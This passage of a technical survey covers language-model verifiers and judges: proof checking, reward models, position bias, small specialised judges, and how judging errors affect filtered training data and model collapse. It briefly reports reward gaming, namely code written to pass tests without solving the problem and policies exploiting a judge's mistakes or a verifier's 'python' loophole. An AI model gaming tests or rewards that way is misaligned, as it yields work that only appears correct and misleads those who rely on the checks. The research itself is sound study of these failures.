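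Most of the difference came from flawed proofs that the smaller models accepted. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof anyway. One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues developed uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

With twelve such prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 errors, compared with only 108 using the strictest prompt alone. Combined this way, the prompts also led it to reject too many correct proofs. Using a more balanced set, and accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable, raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one collection, about level with the frontier models. Much of the smaller model's weakness therefore came from how it checked proofs. A later section discusses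 combining several different weak verifiers, as in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025).

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested models both at writing university-level proofs and at checking 888 proofs that experts had graded. The table shows some of the results as percentages:

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
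|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 66.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 95.2 | 38.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than GLM-5.2 but caught far fewer flawed ones. It may have applied a laxer standard, since it also accepted more of the valid proofs. The test proofs were harder to check than typical ones because the team had chosen plausible proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview-35B gave inconsistent verdicts.

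The team then trained the same 35B model to check proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs. The resulting verifier accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. It outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs, even though the original model could prove only about a quarter of the undergraduate problems. Specialised training can therefore substitute for a good deal of general ability, at least on the kinds of proofs the verifier was trained on.

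*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that a model could accept false claims about unfamiliar mathematics if the proof presented them in a rigorous style. Checking such a claim partly depends on recalling a fact, so dividing the proof into smaller steps may not help. Smaller steps don't guarantee careful checking either. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a 36-billion-parameter verifier approved a step that claimed a general result after proving it for only one input.

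A developer can also let the verifier decline to decide. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised the share of accepted answers that were correct by 31 points on graduate-level science questions and 46 points on a maths competition, but the verifier accepted only 35% and 21% of the attempts, respectively. Discarding so many attempts may be acceptable when answers take little compute to generate, though the training data will probably contain too many easy problems. Choosing answers on which repeated attempts agreed, with the same number of output tokens, worked nearly as well (82.9% correct, compared with 87.6% for the verifier), and the difference could be chance.

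### Tests, reference answers and proof checkers

With a reference answer, the verifier only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 did this for questions with whole-number answers and agreed with a rule-based check 99.31% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small and much weaker model from 2024, matched human verdicts on final answers almost perfectly in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025). In the same paper, checking the reasoning took four more judges, each looking for a different kind of mistake.

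Expert notes can help in the same way. Kong, Wu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to grade other models' reviews of proofs. The model could prove only 2.2% of the doctoral-level problems on its own, but when it could compare each review with an expert's analysis of the proof, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

A matching final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess. A model trained on solutions checked only by their final answers may learn bad reasoning along with correct answers.

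Programs can check some answers without a model. A few lines of code can check a 4×4 Sudoku perfectly, which Qwen-2 7B could not do. For programming problems, a developer can run the solution on test cases, but a solution that passes can still be wrong in cases they don't cover. It can also be written to pass the tests without solving the problem, which is why Reflection AI added a judge after them.

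Formal proof checkers give the strongest guarantee because they check by computer that every step of a proof follows from the rules. The generator can therefore be far more capable than any available judge. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which takes understanding but usually requires reading only a few lines and the definitions they use.

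## Judging which response is better

Many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no correct answer to check, but a judge can still compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers also compare responses to questions that have correct answers, because two correct explanations can differ a lot in clarity.

### Reward models and prompted judges

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers usually make one by replacing a model's last layer and training it on pairs of responses, each with a label for the preferred one. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

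$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}},$$

where $r(x,A)$ is the score of response $A$ to request $x$. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that a person prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response that people actually preferred. Here it is 0.20 if they preferred A and 1.70 if they preferred B, so confident mistakes cost the most.

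Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the training depends only on score differences between responses to the same request, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. A developer who keeps every response scoring above a fixed number is therefore comparing scores across requests, which the training never made comparable.

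The alternative is to show an ordinary language model the request and both responses and ask it to pick the better one, often after some written reasoning. This needs no training on comparisons, and the developer can change the criterion by editing the prompt, but it takes more computation. A reward model can rank 16 responses with 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A prompted judge can also pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which can't happen when each response gets a single score.

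### Which judgements improve with size

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as the labels. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on other people's test sets as training went on. The effect of more training data depended on the kind of test:

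| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses | Loss fell | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Objective knowledge | No improvement on any test | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on harder ones | Loss fell throughout |
| Subjective preference | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The deceptive responses were well written but off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong. The objective tests paired correct answers with incorrect ones on coding, maths, science and instruction-following. The subjective preference labels came from users of Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare chatbots), trained annotators and GPT-4.

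Judges probably improved most steadily on deceptive responses because the flaw is often visible in the text, and they mainly have to learn not to be distracted by good presentation. Early in training, one of the models was right on 82% of held-out StackExchange pairs in which readers preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. The model had quickly learned that longer answers are usually better and needed far more data to learn the exceptions.

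To judge answers to objective questions, a model must know the correct answer or work it out, as it must when checking. Training on votes for forum answers can teach a model to prefer correct answers, but it is a poor way to teach subject knowledge such as chemistry, so a small model that lacks that knowledge gains little from more comparisons.

The flat trend for subjective preference is harder to interpret. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute it partly to style. With more parameters and more training data, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many of the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels favoured long, heavily formatted responses. After the team adjusted for these features, the 72B model did better than the 7B one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it did slightly worse. More training data still didn't help.

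Measuring loss may also have hidden some improvement. Suppose raters are so divided that no judge can match more than 65% of their labels. A judge that matches 65% and is 65% confident each time has an average loss of 0.65. If it makes the same choices with 82% confidence, its loss is 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing at 50% confidence. A model's loss could therefore rise as it grows more confident with training, even if its choices are no worse.

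Accuracy figures from later in the paper avoid this problem. The team also trained 7B and 72B reward models directly on the same set of roughly 800,000 preference pairs, without the StackExchange stage. Averaging the published scores, which adjust for style, gives:

| Kind of test | 7B | 72B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective preference (3 tests) | 81.0% | 82.0% | 1.0 |
| Deceptive responses (3 tests) | 82.4% | 85.9% | 3.6 |
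| Objective knowledge (8 tests) | 72.4% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

A model ten times larger was much better at recognising correct answers but only slightly better at predicting people's preferences. One of the three subjective tests was nearly saturated, at 98%, but the gain on Chatbot Arena preferences was also only 2 points.

Larger models can still learn taste. The StackExchange votes are human preferences, and accuracy on held-out votes improved with size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences in moral dilemmas and found that larger models were closer to them. The fitted curve implies that ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by about a fifth, though size explained only half of the variation. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), the accuracy of judges trained to assess scientific papers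 rose from 61.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% with 32 billion. Size seems to help when the standard is consistent enough to learn, but it can't help a judge predict labels on which raters disagree, or satisfy raters whose tastes differ from those in its training data.

### Prompted judges of different sizes

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested prompted judges from the Qwen3 family with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with several models from other developers. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the labels:

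| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Model size helped most on LLMBar, a set of deceptive pairs in which the worse response often looks better. Most of the gain came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where accuracy rose to 61.7%. This step and the same step on Chatbot Arena were the only changes between neighbouring sizes that remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. On PandaLM, a set of more ordinary comparisons, the smallest model did as well as the largest. The drop on Judge's Verdict, where models give a grade on a three-level scale instead of picking a winner, could be due to chance, since the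 test has only 200 examples.

Even at 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 scored 22 points below the best judge on LLMBar. The 1.7B judge does no better than chance on pairs designed to mislead it, but a developer who tested only on PandaLM would conclude that it is as good as the 32B one.

**Juries.** Asking a judge several times and taking the majority vote helps only if its errors vary. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. But Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model on LLMBar had an error correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Under their model of correlated votes, a correlation of 0.95 would mean the majority of five was still right only 70% of the time. In practice, going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also gained less than independent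 votes would have.

**Agreement with people.** On PandaLM, the best judge, which wasn't a Qwen3 model, agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.753, well below the 0.920 at which the annotators agreed with one another. The human figure is unusually high, probably in part because the team had removed the pairs that most annotators called a tie. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge reached 0.620 and the humans 0.562. A judge can get the higher score without being better than people, because if annotators make different mistakes, a judge that gives the typical verdict will agree with each of them more often than they agree with one another.

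### Position bias

A judge that sees both responses at once can favour one position, unlike a reward model that scores each response separately. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the responses changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12–15% for the MiniMax models. Across their eight main judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that reasoning at length before answering nearly removes one form of it.

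Size is not a reliable guide, however. Like the highly repeatable Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a strong order bias in the study by Norman and colleagues. It almost always reproduced its own verdicts (0.988 out of 1) but favoured one position about 62.5% of the time. These were only two of the 16 judges that took both tests, so consistent judges are not usually this biased. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, was more biased than the much older and weaker GPT-4o-mini, although the team had turned off reasoning in the newer models to keep the comparison even.

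A judge can be sensitive to order without preferring one position overall. If it favors whichever response comes first on some pairs and whichever comes second on equally many others, the two effects cancel in the average. GPT-4o-mini showed little overall preference on MT-Bench, yet swapping the order changed 13% of its verdicts there and 38% on the harder JudgeBench. Across the 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

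Position bias can also depend on the task. Norman and colleagues measured only a small bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the same model's choice depended on the order. The model picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the kind of data the judge will label.

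The usual remedy is to have the model judge each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the computing and loses some data, though probably little of value, because a verdict that changes with the order tends to be little better than a guess, as experiments by Shaik and colleagues showed. Discarding these pairs removes more difficult pairs than easy ones, so the learner gets fewer examples of subtle differences. Swapping the order also doesn't correct biases unrelated to order, such as a preference for longer responses.

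### Small specialised judges

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained judges with only 400 million parameters. Most language models read from left to right, but these read the whole text in both directions and fill in a blank at the end of a sentence such as "The better option is choice ...". Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, as well as one model for all three, and tested them on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs:

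| Judge | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| One combined model, 400M | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

On reasoning, the specialist matched a reward model 175 times its size, but it was well behind on chat, which covers the widest range of requests. Combining the three jobs in one model lowered the score on each by 8 to 15 points. Pan acknowledges that the comparison also favours the small models, because they were given both responses at once while the larger one scored each separately. The result suggests that a narrow preference judge can be tiny, provided the developer knows which specialist each request needs.

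Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, provide better evidence about general-purpose judges because they trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million preference pairs. Their 1.7B model averaged 75.2% over seven benchmarks, ahead of the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. The benchmarks' harder parts show what the small models lacked:

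| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style favours the better response | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Style favours the worse response | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Several equally good answers | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 |

When the better response also looked better, Qwen3-0.6B judged nearly as well as Qwen3-8B. When the worse response looked better, the 0.6B model's accuracy was barely above the 50% it would get by guessing. Average accuracy can hide this weakness when many of the pairs are easy.

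The choice of starting model mattered, as well as its size. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, an 8B model built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5 when style favoured the worse response, against 70.1 for the Qwen3 model of the same size. On JudgeBench, the Llama-based model averaged 80.0%, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 86.2% at its highest effort setting. The Llama-based model was well behind o3-mini on reasoning and coding but ahead on knowledge.

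The small models also depended on good labels. As with document grading, a small judge can apply a standard that it could not have set itself. In a test of one round of the process, having language models check the preference pairs without human guidance raised the reward model's average by only 0.1 points. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while labels from people who could also use search engines, run code and consult language models added 3.2.

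### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark than the original RewardBench, and tested whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. For most of its 1,865 requests, the judge has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Reward models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

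One part of the benchmark checks whether the gap between a reward model's scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among its scores for right ones. Ordinary accuracy does not measure this. Suppose the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" a score of 5, "green" 1 and "brown" 0. Its accuracy is perfect because it ranks both correct answers above the wrong one. But a model trained on these scores would gain four points by switching from "green" to "red" and only one by switching from "brown" to "green", so the training would mostly teach it to say "red".

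Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed model. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, with reinforcement learning. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good.

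Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They came from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is also the base model of Tulu 3. Results also dropped when the reward model's training requests differed from those used in the reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a reward model is less accurate on kinds of text it hasn't seen, which a benchmark of other models' responses wouldn't show. But a judge similar to the learner risks sharing its errors, which a later section covers.

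Malik and colleagues conclude that high benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. Their evidence is limited to seventeen reward models and one policy, but newer work supports their conclusion. In the creative-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), judges with higher accuracy on a fixed test usually trained worse policies. Part of the problem is overoptimization, in which the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A later section discusses how this depends on the judge's size. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the high scorer itself.

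## How many judging errors a filtered dataset can bear

Every judge described so far makes mistakes, so any filter built on one lets through some bad examples, but a model can often learn correctly despite them. If 90 of 100 cat photographs are labeled "cat" and 10 are labeled "dog", a model trained on them will probably still learn to label cats correctly, because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an exact threshold for filtered data.

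### The breakdown point

Suppose a model, the generator, has labelled a large set of examples, and a share $p$ of its labels are wrong. A judge keeps each right label with probability $\phi$ and each wrong one with probability $\psi$. The filtered data then contain right and wrong labels in the ratio $(1-p)\phi$ to $p\psi$. The right ones are in the majority when

$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

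The breakdown point $p_\star$ is the share of wrong labels in the raw data above which filtering no longer works. When $p$ equals $p_\star$, the filter's precision is exactly 50%. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and some other idealised conditions, the learner matches the best possible classifier whenever $p$ is below $p_\star$. When $p$ is above $p_\star$, the learner gives the opposite answer to that classifier every time, because it has learned the two labels the wrong way round.

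Take 1,000 examples of which 600 have wrong labels, so $p = 0.6$:

| Judge | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Breakdown point | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi = 0.8$, $\psi = 0.4$ | 320 | 240 | 0.67 | Succeeds |
| $\phi = 0.7$, $\psi = 0.6$ | 280 | 360 | 0.54 | Fails |

With no filter, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equal and the breakdown point is 0.5, so the learner would fail on the raw data, which is only 40% right. It succeeds with the first judge's filtering, even though 43% of what that judge keeps is wrong. The second judge raises the share of right data only to 44%, so the learner still fails.

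The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of $\psi$ to $\phi$. A judge that keeps 8% of the right labels and 4% of the wrong ones has the same breakdown point as one that keeps 80% and 40%. The first judge leaves a tenth as many examples, but that doesn't matter if the supply is unlimited. A developer with plenty of raw data can therefore benefit from making a mediocre judge stricter, as long as this lowers the fraction of kept labels that are wrong.

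The theorem needs several conditions:

- There are two classes, equally common, and the error rates are the same for both.
- The filter decides on each example independently of the others.
- The learner is a linear classifier that trains only on the filtered data.
- Any two examples from the same class are about equally similar to each other.

The last condition matters because if all the examples in a class are equally similar to one another, there are no groups of related examples in which mistakes could concentrate. Real data contain many such groups.

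### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a filtered set of 10,000 answers is 98% right, but the judge treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The 200 wrong answers might then include 150 of the 160 answers about years such as 1900. The learner would get those years wrong, even though the dataset's overall error rate is far from the threshold. More data filtered by the same judge wouldn't help, because it would contain the same mistake.

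Simulations by Feng and colleagues show this effect on a small scale. Their judge was a linear classifier tilted slightly from the true one, so it misjudged the same 8% of cases every time. The learner did best with about 10,000 filtered examples and got worse with more. Presumably the first examples mostly reduced random error, while later ones taught the learner the judge's mistakes more precisely.

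The judge can also make the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose the generator gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and two judges each get 20 wrong as well. Each judge keeps the labels it agrees with. The first judge is wrong on the same 20 questions as the generator, so it keeps all 100 labels, including the 20 wrong ones. The second is wrong on a different 20, so it rejects every wrong label and keeps 60 of the 80 right ones. The two judges are equally accurate, but the first has a breakdown point of 0.5 and the second has a breakdown point of 1.

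Real judges do share errors with generators, especially when both are the same model. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

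A breakdown point depends on the generator as well as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B missed far more of a strong generator's wrong maths answers than of a weak one's. If it accepted 90% of the right answers from both, its breakdown point would be 0.74 with the weak generator but only 0.52 with the strong one, which is barely better than no filter. The strong generator would also make fewer errors, so its data might still be usable.

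Patterned errors do more damage when the learner can adapt to them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic with reinforcement learning. Random mistakes by the verifier mostly slowed training. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy eventually fell almost to zero. A filter applied once to a fixed dataset can't create that kind of feedback loop, but repeated filtering can come closer to it.

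### Model collapse and answers with many ways to be wrong

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on model-generated data, particularly over several rounds. Feng and colleagues use the term whenever a model trained on generated data is worse than the model that generated it. They tested whether filtering the data prevents collapse, using a problem with exact answers. The problem was to find the five eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix, which are numbers that a standard program can calculate.

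The generator was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on 200,000 matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate with the highest probability under the generator was that accurate for only 19.2%. The generator's probabilities therefore didn't help in finding the accurate answers.

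The team then trained new transformers on up to 10 million matrices with the generator's answers. An artificial judge kept every accurate answer and let through a fixed share of the inaccurate ones. Without filtering, the new model was worse than the generator, despite training on 50 times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model outperformed the generator once the judge's breakdown point reached about 0.65.

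Feng and colleagues say that 0.65 is close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 20.2%, which implies an error rate of about 0.80. If the 20.2% applies here, a judge with a breakdown point of 0.65 lets through 54% of the inaccurate answers, and only about a third of the answers it keeps are accurate. The new model would then have beaten the generator despite training mostly on inaccurate answers.

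This is plausible, because the majority rule comes from having only two labels, so every mistake on an example gives the same wrong label. Eigenvalues can be wrong in any direction, so the errors may partly cancel, and a model can learn the right answer even when less than half of the data supports it.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, found no breakdown point at all in a similar test with programs. They had Qwen3-4B write solutions to programming problems, then trained it on 1,300 of them alongside a fixed set of reference solutions. They varied only how many of the 1,300 passed all the tests. The starting model solved 20.4% of new problems on the first attempt:

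| Share of generated solutions that were correct | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions, and it is still positive when three quarters are wrong. In a related experiment, solutions that each failed at least one test didn't change first-attempt success, but they reduced the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about three points. The reference solutions and the variety of ways a program can fail probably both protected the model, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

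The same paper compared the effects of accepting incorrect solutions and rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with incorrect ones lowered performance by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem and filling the dataset from the rest lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This supports using a strict standard when answers take little compute to generate.

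The team made sure that each problem kept the same number of solutions, but real judges don't reject right answers evenly across problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A strict filter of that kind could remove the hard problems from the data entirely.

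### When the stronger model selected worse data

Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on news summaries, where they compared two real models as judges. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. Each filter kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the results for training a fresh copy of Llama-2:

- An ideal judge kept the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones.
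- Llama-3 kept the summaries it found most predictable, meaning those with the lowest perplexity.
- Llama-2 did the same with its own summaries.

The ideal judge did best. A model trained on its selections, only 12.5% of the summaries, beat one trained on the whole collection of professional summaries. Llama-2's selections also produced a model better than the generator, but Llama-3's were no better than random ones, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 and had trained on the professional summaries of these articles.

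The result seems to contradict the evidence that models judge other models' answers better than their own, probably because neither model was checking the summaries for errors. Llama-2's lowest-perplexity summaries were probably of articles that were easy for it to summarise. Different texts would be predictable to Llama-3, for reasons that may have little to do with Llama-2's errors. Llama-3 might well have been the better judge if it had read each article and looked for errors in the summary. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't assume a stronger model's scores are more useful.

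The breakdown point correctly predicted the order of the judges. Summaries are seldom simply right or wrong, so the team calculated it by treating a summary with a word-overlap score of 0.3 as 30% right. A developer can calculate the breakdown point the same way before training, using a sample with trusted answers. The learner's test used the same word-overlap score, so some agreement between the breakdown point and the test results was to be expected.

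### Keeping hard examples, easy examples or everything

A judge can select by difficulty as well as correctness. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out when each choice is best for a linear classifier. They represent the truth, the generator and the judge as directions in space. The label each one gives an example depends on which side of the line perpendicular to its direction the example falls on.

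The alignment between two of these is the cosine of the angle between their directions. If $\rho$ is the generator's alignment with the truth and $\rho_*$ is the judge's, then

$$\text{generator's error rate} = \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{judge's error rate} = \frac{\arccos\rho_*}{\pi}.$$

The formula follows from geometry. Two lines that cross at an angle $\theta$ disagree only about points in the two wedges between them, which take up $2\theta$ of the full circle's $2\pi$. An alignment of 1 means no errors and 0 means guessing, but even 0.9 means an error rate of 14%. The theory also uses a third alignment, between the judge and the generator, which measures how much their errors overlap.

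Hard examples are those near the judge's dividing line. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if a filter with a nearly perfect judge must keep a given share of a very large dataset, it should keep the hardest examples when the generator is nearly perfect and the easiest when the generator is poor.

Suppose the examples are spread evenly around a circle, the judge is perfect and the generator is wrong 10% of the time. All of the generator's errors lie within 18 degrees of the true line. The hardest quarter of the examples lies within 22.5 degrees of the line, so it contains every error, and 40% of its labels are wrong. Hard examples are the most useful for locating the line exactly, but only if their labels are right.

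The theorem compares filters that keep the same share of the data, so it doesn't say whether to filter in the first place. The paper's simulations address that by comparing hard examples with random ones. Keeping everything was best when data were scarce or the generator was poor. Discarding the easier examples helped only when data were plentiful and the generator was strong. (The settings listed for the strong generator can't all be true at once, since they have the generator and the judge both matching the truth but not each other. This is presumably a misprint.)

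The team saw a similar pattern with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using one model both to label images and to select them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, the learner performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels. Over repeated rounds of training on a model's own labels, using all the data made the model worse, while keeping only hard examples that passed the label check preserved its performance. These judges were far from perfect, so the experiments go beyond what the theorem covers.

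Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain conflicting results on AIME, a maths competition. On the 2024 competition as a whole, Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen solutions and 53.3% after training on the full set of 59,000 they came from. On hard questions alone, other researchers found that scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the results differ because the base model is a strong generator for typical questions but a weak one for hard questions.

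This reading is rather loose. As the paper notes elsewhere, a larger model such as DeepSeek's R1 wrote the solutions in datasets of this kind, so the base model's ability doesn't determine how many are wrong. The hard-question datasets also came from different sources, and scores didn't always rise with size (52.1% with 10,000 examples from one source, 47.9% with 114,000 from another). A simpler explanation is that a model needs far fewer examples to use skills it already has than to learn new ones.

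### Weak judges that only choose what to label

The judge can be much weaker if something more reliable supplies the labels afterwards. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) studies this case. A weak model, called a surrogate, picks which unlabelled examples are worth labelling, and the learner then trains on their true labels. A mistake by the surrogate wastes some labelling effort but adds no wrong labels to the data.

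The main experiment used images from a car's cameras, and the task was to tell whether each image showed another car. The strongest surrogate had trained on 14,720 labelled images and the weakest on a tenth of those. Each surrogate selected from a separate pool of 34,345 images, favouring those it was least certain about. The learner's error was about the same whichever surrogate had made the selection. When the pool was cut to 3,434 images, the weakest surrogate's selections were the best.

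The learner also did better with selected images than with the whole pool, as long as the filter kept at least about 40% of the pool. When the filter kept less than about 30%, a mild preference for uncertain images worked much better than a strong one. Favouring easy images was always worse than choosing at random, but in simulations with few examples per input feature, easy examples were often the better choice.

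All the models here were simple classifiers using features from a much larger pretrained network, so even the weakest surrogate had a good description of each image. Still, the experiment suggests that finding informative examples takes a less capable model than recognising wrong labels does, which fits GPT-2's success in ranking instructions by difficulty.

### Retraining repeatedly with the same judge

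Developers often repeat a cycle in which a model generates data, a judge filters it, and the model trains on what is left before generating more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed what happens if the judge is slightly biased and never changes.

The simplest version of their model estimates a single number. Suppose the true average of some quantity is 10, and a model trained on a little real data puts it at 11.5. The model generates values around its estimate with a standard deviation of 2. The judge accepts values between 6 and 12, a range that includes the truth but has its centre at 9. The average of the accepted values becomes the model's next estimate. With very large samples, the estimates are:

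| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 10.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 9.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 9.36 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 9.20 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 9.00 | 1.00 |

The first round removes most of the error, because the judge cuts off the values that are much too high. In later rounds, the estimate passes the true value and keeps moving towards the centre of the judge's range. A developer who saw the first result and ran more rounds would make the model worse.

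Yi and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from several inputs. The judge accepts an example if its value is close enough to what the judge's own parameters, $\theta_c$, would predict. If $\hat\theta_k$ is the model's estimate after $k$ rounds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \;\le\; c^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + d\,\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{c^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j},$$

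where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $n_j$ is the number of accepted examples per parameter in round $j$. The first term shrinks every round, so the model gradually loses what it learned from the real data. The second is sampling noise, and it disappears only if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. With a constant number, the bound allows the model to keep fluctuating around the judge's parameters.

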